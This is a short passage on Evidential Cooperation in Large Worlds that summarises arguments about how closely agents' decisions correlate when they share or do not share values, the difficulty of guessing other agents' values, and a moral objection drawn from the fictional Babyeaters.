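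In *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, DiGiovanni (2025) argues that agents' decisions are plausibly much more closely correlated with those of agents who share their values than with those of agents who don't. Buhler (2023) gives a reason to expect this in *Why I think ECL shouldn't make you update your cause prio*. Two minds that reason alike usually do so because they share an origin, which probably gives them similar values too. For example, we would sooner expect Alice's decision after lunch to match her decision before lunch than to match that of an alien who accepts the same decision theory.

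Nguyen thinks the correlation with agents who have other values is strong enough, but acknowledges that this is highly contested. We would also have to guess what those agents value. Nguyen and the co-author suggest that such agents probably want more resources, and so more opportunities to trade. This is plausible, but it doesn't tell us which of many possible compromises to choose. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) treats this problem as bargaining under uncertainty about others' values and circumstances. According to its *Overview*, the Center on Long-Term Risk, which did some of the research on Oesterheld's idea, doesn't currently consider it a priority.

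There is also a moral objection. If some of the distant reasoners are like the Babyeaters, a sum that includes their values gives us a reason to promote baby-eating here. Most people would want to exclude such values. But if the Babyeaters reason as we do, our excluding them is evidence that they will exclude ours.
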